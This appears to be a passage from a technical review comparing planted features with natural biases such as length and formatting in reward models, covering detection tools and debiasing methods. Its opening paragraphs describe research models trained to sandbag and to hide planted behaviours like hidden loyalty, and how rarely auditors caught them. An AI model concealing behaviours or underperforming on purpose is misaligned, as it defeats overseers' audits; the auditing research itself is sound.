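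Planted behaviors in language models can be hard to find too. Kocher and colleagues describe another exercise in which auditors examined five models, two of them trained to underperform on certain tasks. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

### The same behavior planted in different ways

A tool's success rate at finding planted behaviors may depend partly on how the behaviors were planted. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this with 14 behaviors, such as flattery and a hidden loyalty to one country's interests. They planted each one in Llama 3.3 70B by training on either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it. They then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models.

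An investigating agent found the behavior in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of attempts on the hardest group, which had learned the same 14 behaviors from demonstrations and received the stronger training. Tools that read a model's internal state raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points in the hardest.

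Planted features in preference data are more like demonstrations than descriptions, since the training pairs show which responses win but not why. The lower figure is therefore the better guide, but only a rough one, because nobody trains a reward model to hide its biases.

Some broad behaviors were easy to detect because they appear in ordinary responses. The agent reliably found flattery, for example, by chatting with the model. A diffuse style may be obvious in what a model writes even if it leaves only a weak trace inside the model. With a reward model, the style becomes visible only after someone compares scores or trains a policy.

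A weakly learned behavior is harder to find, which could explain part of the effect of mixing in Minder and colleagues' work. Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this when they used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. Within each family of models with the same quirk, they adjusted the training so that nearly all versions showed the quirk about equally often.

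Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data no longer reliably hid the quirks when their strength was held constant. One of the tools used to detect them was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal vectors. In eight comparisons, mixing made the oracle substantially less accurate twice and substantially more accurate twice, and it made little difference in the other four.

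Other changes made the quirks much harder to find. The team rebuilt the DPO stage of an open model's training and worked the quirk into the original preference data. Of their seven methods, this one is the closest to planting a feature in a reward model's data. It usually gave the lowest or second-lowest detection scores with the oracle and with steering.

Training a fresh model on the outputs of a model with a planted quirk hid the quirk even better. The oracle was right 16.3% of the time for these copies, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. The team suggests this is because the fresh models learn the quirk from ordinary-looking responses and don't pick up the unnatural style of the original training data.

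The side effects of careless planting can also make a behavior harder to detect. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) reexamined 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues. They found that the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal vectors into words, worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge and conversational ability. The correlation between the tool's performance and scores on a standard knowledge test was 0.76. Damage from narrow training apparently makes the tool's output less clear.

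### Finding a correlation and recognising a shortcut

One clear weakness of a fixed phrase as a test is that anyone with the training data can find it by counting. In 10,000 pairs, with the phrase in 20% of them and α = 70%, the weakest positive correlation that Li and colleagues planted, the phrase appears in 1,400 chosen responses and 600 rejected ones. If it had no connection with the label, those counts would typically differ by about 45. The actual difference of 800 is 18 times as large. Among a million unrelated phrases, the largest such ratio would be only about 5 by chance.

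Natural correlations are just as easy to find by counting. If we assume that the formats of the two responses are independent, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 25 for the UltraFeedback rates that Zhang and colleagues report for lists. The natural preference for lists is therefore at least as visible in UltraFeedback as the planted phrase would be in the smaller dataset.

A developer who discovers that the planted phrase "Yes, you are right." predicts the label will see at once that it shouldn't earn a reward, whatever the question. With a natural feature such as lists, the developer still has to decide how much of the preference is justified, and that judgment is a large part of detecting a natural bias.

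Counting also requires someone to decide what to count. Software can list every phrase in a dataset, but it can't list every tone, argument structure or degree of confidence in the same way. Planting a diffuse style would test this step much better than planting a phrase. Adebayo and colleagues' experiments with blurred backgrounds suggest that the test would be harder.

However mixed or diffuse a planted feature is, the experimenter has a clean model to compare with. Szablewski and colleagues found that tools generally worked better when they could compare a model with an earlier version. For a planted feature, the ideal comparison is a reward model trained on the same data without the marker, because the two models should differ in little else. There is no equivalent comparison for a natural bias. If the reward model learned the bias from the preference data, it learned it alongside everything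 it learned about quality. If the bias came from the base model, comparing the reward model with the base model might not reveal it at all, because both have it.

Researchers could measure how much this matters by giving two groups of auditors the same reward model, and giving only one group the clean version as well. The model would contain a planted style and natural biases already confirmed with edited pairs, like the pairs Zhang and colleagues made by removing bold type. If the group without the clean version found the planted style no more often than the natural biases, planted styles would be a reasonable substitute for natural biases in tests of detection.

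## Whether planted features are easier to remove than natural biases

A method that removes a planted feature may be much less effective against a natural bias. Papers differ in their base models, data and measures, so the fairest comparisons come from papers that tried one method on both kinds of bias. Li and colleagues did this with DIR, which adds a penalty to reward model training so that a small classifier can't predict the bias label from the model's internal representation. They kept the penalty's weight, λ, at 1 in all their main experiments.

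For planted formatting, DIR lowered the list version's win rate from 92.5% to 52.0%, where 50% means no consistent preference. For length, a natural bias, it lowered the correlation between reward and response length from 0.533 to 0.468. Relative to a 50% win rate and zero correlation, DIR removed 95% of the formatting bias and 12% of the length bias.

The same paper makes an even closer comparison, using one reward model with both kinds of bias. Li and colleagues planted "Yes, you are right." in 80% of the HelpSteer3 pairs, with α = 70%, and penalized the phrase and length together. The standard model was 6.7 points less accurate when the rejected response had the phrase than on unmarked pairs. With both penalties, the loss was 1.5 points, about 78% less. The correlation with length fell by only 9%, from 0.467 to 0.424. At an injection rate of 40%, the phrase hardly affected the standard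 model, so the comparison isn't possible.

### What a correlation with length measures

These percentages exaggerate the contrast because the measures have different zero points. The list test compares two versions of the same response, so a reward model that ignores formatting should show no consistent preference. A correlation compares responses with different content. If longer responses are better on average, a reward model that ignores length will still give them higher scores.

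Suppose that a reward is quality plus b times length, with quality and length both measured in standard deviations, and that ρ is the correlation between the two. The correlation r between reward and length is then

r = (ρ + b) / √(1 + 2ρb + b²).

The bonus b can be recovered from r for any assumed ρ. The following values are the author's own:

| Correlation that length deserves (ρ) | Bonus before DIR | Bonus after DIR | Share removed |
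|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 16% |
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 24% |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 52% |
| 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 80% |

The same drop in correlation could therefore mean that DIR barely touched the bias or that it removed most of it.

The test set gives some reason to favor the upper rows. Li and colleagues measured the correlation on RM-Bench, where each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, each in three versions: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one in Markdown. Longer responses there are no more likely to be correct. But a detailed correct answer may still be more useful than a short one. The correlation also pools responses to different prompts, and the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't make scores comparable across prompts.

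Pooling data across prompts can hide biases within individual prompts. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested an existing correction that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the estimate. Across five reward models, it cut the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, the four strongest models ended up favoring shorter responses, and in three of them this new bias was larger than the original one.

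RM-Bench also allows style bias to be measured without correlation, by comparing accuracy on three kinds of pairs. Easy pairs give the richer style to the correct response, Hard pairs give it to the incorrect one, and Normal pairs give both responses the same style. A reward model that ignored style should be about equally accurate on all three. With λ at 1, DIR scored 88.9% on Easy and 47.9% on Hard, a gap of 41 points. With λ at 10, it scored 74.9% and 64.4%, a gap of 10.5 points.

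DIR can evidently remove much more of the natural bias than its main result suggests, but Li and colleagues report that λ = 10 significantly reduced accuracy on RewardBench. The planted formatting bias disappeared at a tenth of that strength. This difference is better evidence than the two percentages that the natural bias is harder to remove.

### One penalty on a phrase, on length and on demographic groups

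In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang and colleagues also tested the two penalties of their causal reward model, conditional and unconditional, on planted and natural biases. For the planted phrase, they reported the share of prompts for which all 50 sampled responses contained it.

Their length experiment has no comparable number. They trained reward models on ordinary Alpaca preference data, used them to train policies, and plotted how well the policies did against the model they started from. Both of their penalties did better than a standard reward model combined with a direct penalty on length. The plotted score is 50 plus the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, so a policy that wins 60% of comparisons and loses 40% scores 70.

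They also ranked 50 responses per prompt with each reward model and computed the average length at each rank. Stronger penalties moved shorter responses towards the top, so the penalty does affect the preference for length. However, this test can't determine how strong the penalty should be, because a very strong one could simply favor the shortest response.

Another natural bias in the paper does have numbers. Wang and colleagues selected 35,567 dialogues that mention demographic groups and trained on 90% of them. They then asked the resulting policies for decisions such as whether a patient should get priority for a kidney transplant. The scores below measure how much age, race and gender shift those decisions, with lower scores meaning less discrimination:

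| Test | Standard | Conditional penalty | Unconditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted phrase in all 50 responses | 92.67% | 19.78% | 62.64% |
| Demographic bias, overall | 0.121 | 0.084 | 0.058 |

The conditional penalty did far better than the unconditional one on the planted phrase, but worse on the natural bias. One likely reason is that the conditional form suits a phrase placed according to the label, as explained earlier. When a feature sways annotators, it affects the label instead, and for this case the condition that Wang and colleagues derive from their causal diagram is the unconditional one.

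The demographic scores have no error bars and vary a lot by attribute. For implicit gender bias, the conditional penalty scored worse than the standard reward model, 0.264 against 0.181. The reversal could therefore be partly luck, but a developer who chose between the two penalties using only the planted phrase would have picked the one with the worse overall score on natural demographic bias.

### A preference for length that the averages don't explain

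Li and colleagues trained their length models on Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, a public collection of about 77,000 preference pairs. They report in a footnote that the chosen texts average 622.86 tokens and the rejected ones 707.24. Both counts include the prompt, which is the same for the two responses, so the chosen responses were about 84 tokens shorter on average. The standard reward model still gave longer responses higher scores.

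Planting a marker in the data doesn't produce this result. When the planted phrase appeared more often in rejected responses (α = 30%), the standard reward model learned to penalize it. Li and colleagues conclude that the Bradley-Terry objective itself makes reward models prone to learning simple patterns such as length. But that objective doesn't favor long responses over short ones, so the direction of the bias must have another source.

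It could still come from the data, because an average doesn't show which response is usually longer. Suppose the chosen response is 50 tokens longer in nine pairs out of ten and 1,294 tokens shorter in the tenth. The chosen responses would then be 84 tokens shorter on average, but picking the longer response would be right 90% of the time.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues (not the team behind the causal reward model) trained on the same collection and say that surface cues in it do predict the chosen response. They cite earlier work in which the longer response was chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets.

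A reward model could also learn to favor length because of features that accompany it, even if length itself does not predict the label. Structure may be one such feature, if structured responses tend to be longer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from the Skywork data. When only one response was structured, for example as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, which is close to the α of 70% in many planted experiments.

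The base model is another possible source of natural biases. Li and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through preference training. A reward model built from a language model gets a new final layer but inherits the internal representation, in which "long and detailed" may already lie close to "good". If so, training the new layer to reward quality would also teach it to reward length. This is the author's hypothesis, and the evidence on it is mixed.

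Zhang and colleagues' formatting experiment is evidence against strong inheritance, at least for lists. Their reward model also started from an instruction-tuned Llama, but it showed almost no preference for lists when its training data contained none.

*Patterning in Practice*, however, reports evidence that suggests natural bias doesn't come from the data alone. The team computed a set of weights for the Skywork pairs using Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, and retrained other models on the same weighted data. Accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs rose by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. Before the reweighting, the three models had similar accuracy on these pairs, between 41.5% and 46.6%. If the data alone produced the bias, the same weights should have helped Llama more.

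A direct test would be to train one reward model from a base model and another from its instruction-tuned version, using preference data in which chosen and rejected responses have balanced lengths. If only the second reward model preferred longer responses, that preference would have to come from the instruction tuning.

### Reweighting the pairs behind a natural bias

The weights come from a method called patterning, which estimates how much each training pair contributes to a bias. The team samples many slightly altered copies of a trained reward model and records how the loss on each training pair varies with the loss on each RM-Bench split. If a pair's loss tends to fall when the Hard loss falls, giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy.

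They then choose a target, such as a lower loss on Hard and a higher one on Easy, and solve for the smallest change in weights that should produce it. About 5% of the 74,508 pairs received a negative weight, which the team implemented by swapping the chosen and rejected responses. Finally they retrained the model from the start. These are accuracies averaged over five runs:

| RM-Bench prompts | Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard |
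|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| | Patterned | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |
| Chat | Original | 90.5% | 73.2% | 29.9% |
| | Patterned | 65.5% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Code | Original | 73.0% | 52.2% | 29.1% |
| | Patterned | 73.2% | 52.9% | 29.4% |
| Sensitive but answerable | Original | 96.3% | 92.2% | 74.9% |
| | Patterned | 52.2% | 75.4% | 89.1% |

Overall, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0. Most of the fall follows necessarily from removing the bonus for length and formatting, which helps a reward model on Easy pairs.

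One set of weights closed the gap between Easy and Hard in chat, left it unchanged in code, and reversed it on sensitive prompts that should get an answer. The natural preference for style evidently differs between kinds of prompt, whereas a phrase planted at the same α throughout the data has one ideal bonus, so one correction can work everywhere.

The team traced much of the damage on answerable prompts to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. The longer response in these pairs was correctly preferred because it answered the question. Patterning had cut the pairs' average weight to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and swapped the labels of 27% of them. When the team reset these weights to 1, the loss on answerable Easy pairs shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the overall gain on Hard was 14.6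 points.

A finer target, which set separate goals for each kind of prompt, nearly eliminated the damage on answerable prompts. But it raised Hard accuracy by only 10.2 points overall. It also lowered the score on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target.

These gains are probably somewhat inflated. Patterning is not explicitly directed at length, but it uses losses from RM-Bench, which is also the main test. The team also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing targets, so neither benchmark is fully independent.

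### Asking people how much of a preference is deserved

Planting experiments assume that a marker adds nothing to quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked people whether natural features add to quality, studying length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite responses to show more of one feature, then rewrite the results to remove that feature, so that both versions in each pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

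The researchers report skew, which is how often a model chooses the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, which is how often its choice differs from that of the human majority. High skew doesn't always mean a severe bias. Models chose structured responses 89.5% of the time, but reward models differed from the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, because people usually preferred the structured version too. For vagueness and jargon, miscalibration was above 50%.

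Across all five features, the amount of the feature correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's, so the model rewarded features that people mildly disliked. This is stronger evidence of bias than a correlation with length alone, because it compares the reward model with human judgments of the same pairs.

To reduce the biases, the researchers fine-tuned the reward models on added pairs in which the version with more of the feature loses. The average difference between model and human skew fell by about half, from 20.5 to 10.0 points, but miscalibration fell by only about a sixth, from 39.4% to 32.5%. The two measures can improve by different amounts because a model can prefer long responses as often as people do but still prefer them on the wrong prompts.

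RewardExplainer, published in September 2026, uses a similar fix when it adds a discovered bias to rejected responses. The number of added pairs matters a great deal. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 evenly matched pairs with exactly one structured response, which wins 65.5% of the time. By the formula from the first section, adding 310 pairs in which the structured response loses would bring the ideal bonus to zero, and adding 1,000 would turn it into a penalty of 0.72. If people often like the feature, even a bonus of zero may be too low.

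BiasReducer, also from September 2026, measured RRM's gains on benchmarks of natural biases. These gains can't be compared with RRM's planted-phrase result, which is a curve showing how often best-of-n selected responses containing the phrase.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one bias can lead a policy to exploit another, which they call reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an existing reward model and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and did four runs at each value.

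As λ rose, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with open answers, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the length penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed where they were before training, so the penalty caused both changes.

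A simple case shows how this can happen even if the reward model's bonus for confidence never changes. The derivation is the author's own, for a setting like the one in which Lamparth and colleagues prove their results. Suppose that length and confidence are normally distributed in the starting policy's responses, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is ρ. If the reward adds a fixed bonus per unit of each, the best policy under a drift penalty of strength τ shifts average confidence by

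(confidence bonus + ρ × length bonus) / τ.

Suppose the confidence bonus is 0.3, the length bonus is 0.5, τ = 0.5, and longer answers hedge more, with ρ = −0.4. Average confidence then rises by (0.3 − 0.2)/0.5 = 0.2. Removing the length bonus triples this rise to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, because the bonus had favored longer answers, which tended to be less confident.

A test with a single marker would miss this for two reasons. A marker inserted at random is uncorrelated with the other features of a response, so ρ is about zero, and removing the marker's bonus changes nothing else. Even if other features did shift, a test that counts only the marker wouldn't record the change.

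Accuracy on fixed response pairs doesn't help either, because ρ describes the policy's own responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same reward model, correction and test set, with identical scores, can lead to four different outcomes depending on the starting policy. The correction can succeed, succeed with side effects, strengthen another bias, or make responses worse without strengthening another bias. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every test response.

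They also prove that an evaluator can tell the outcomes apart by comparing the policies trained before and after the correction, as long as the evaluator knows the true reward and tracks the other spurious features. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and flattery. They surveyed 30 papers on reducing bias, and none reported enough information to confirm a clean success.

The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can do harm, but weaker evidence that confidence was the cause, because shorter answers may also leave out reasoning that the policy needed to get the facts right. A length penalty also doesn't shift every feature correlated with length. The measure of flattery didn't change significantly in the training experiment. An increase might have been expected, because in a separate study of eight language models, responses that endorsed a user's questionable behavior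 were about 125 characters shorter than the rest.

### Why markers are easier to remove

Several differences between markers and natural biases could explain these results. A marker is usually either present or absent, whereas length varies continuously. DIR's label for length records only which response is longer, so it treats a difference of five tokens the same as a difference of 500. Li and colleagues chose this label because predicting exact lengths from the internal representation was very difficult. Some of DIR's weakness on length may therefore come from the label.

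But in the formatting experiment, DIR removed most of the natural preference for lists along with the planted one. This suggests that how easily a feature can be removed depends more on whether it is discrete than on whether it was planted.

A feature's relation to quality explains more of the difference in how easily planted features and natural biases can be removed. Removing a reward model's bonus for a random phrase does no harm, but the pairs with short refusals show that correcting for length can also remove a sound preference for answering the question. The drop in RewardBench accuracy at λ = 10 fits this explanation.

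A feature's independence from other features matters most once someone trains a policy, as the length penalty showed, but it may also matter within a reward model. If length, lists and jargon tend to occur together, a model that can no longer use one of them can recover much of the same signal from the others.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, by Hermann and colleagues (2023), describes a property that planting rates don't control, a feature's availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. The paper distinguishes this from predictivity, which is how reliably the feature indicates the label. In experiments with synthetic data that varied the two independently, networks with even one hidden layer relied too much on the more available feature when another was more predictive. Linear models were relatively free of this tendency.

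In a planting experiment, α sets how predictive the marker is, but how available it is depends on its form. A fixed opening sentence is about as available as a feature can be, so it is easy for a reward model to learn and for DIR's classifier to find. High availability can thus make a bias both stronger and easier to remove. Two experiments at α = 70% may differ greatly in difficulty if one plants a sentence and the other a faint change of tone.

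However, availability can't fully explain the Skywork puzzle. If length predicted that a response would lose, a network that could easily extract length should learn to penalize it. The preference for longer responses must still come from some other feature, the distribution of lengths, or the base model.

### What a failed planted test is worth

If planted markers are easier to remove than natural biases, a method that fails to remove one has failed under favorable conditions. The experimenter knows exactly what the marker is, nothing about it is worth preserving, and a method that uses labels for the marker gets perfect ones. A developer could reasonably reject a method that fails this test before spending money on human judgments or policy training.

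Suppose 95% of the methods that work on natural biases pass a planted test, and 60% of the methods that don't work on them also pass. Passing then raises the odds that a method works on natural biases by a factor of only 1.6, while failing lowers them by a factor of eight. The test can therefore rule out many bad methods with little effort, even though it can't confirm that a method works.

Failure on a planted feature predicts failure on natural biases only if the planted feature is easier for that method to remove, which isn't always true. At α = 1 the marker predicts the label perfectly wherever it appears, so a method that isn't told about the marker has to remove a stronger shortcut than length usually is. If the marker is a rare phrase, ties collected without knowledge of it may never contain it, although they nearly always differ in length. In both cases a method could fail the planted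 test and still help with natural biases.

Classifier researchers have run into a similar problem. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024), Bell and colleagues found that results differ substantially between benchmarks, with the best methods on one performing poorly on another. They conclude that some benchmarks don't meaningfully measure how well methods perform, and recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand.

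Reward model experiments show signs of the same disagreement. InfoRM handled the planted phrase well in Li and colleagues' grid, but in their length experiments it produced policies with slightly lower average accuracy than the models they started from. The disagreement is more direct in the results for the two forms of the causal reward model. The unconditional penalty would have failed a strict planted test, yet it had the lowest overall score for demographic bias.
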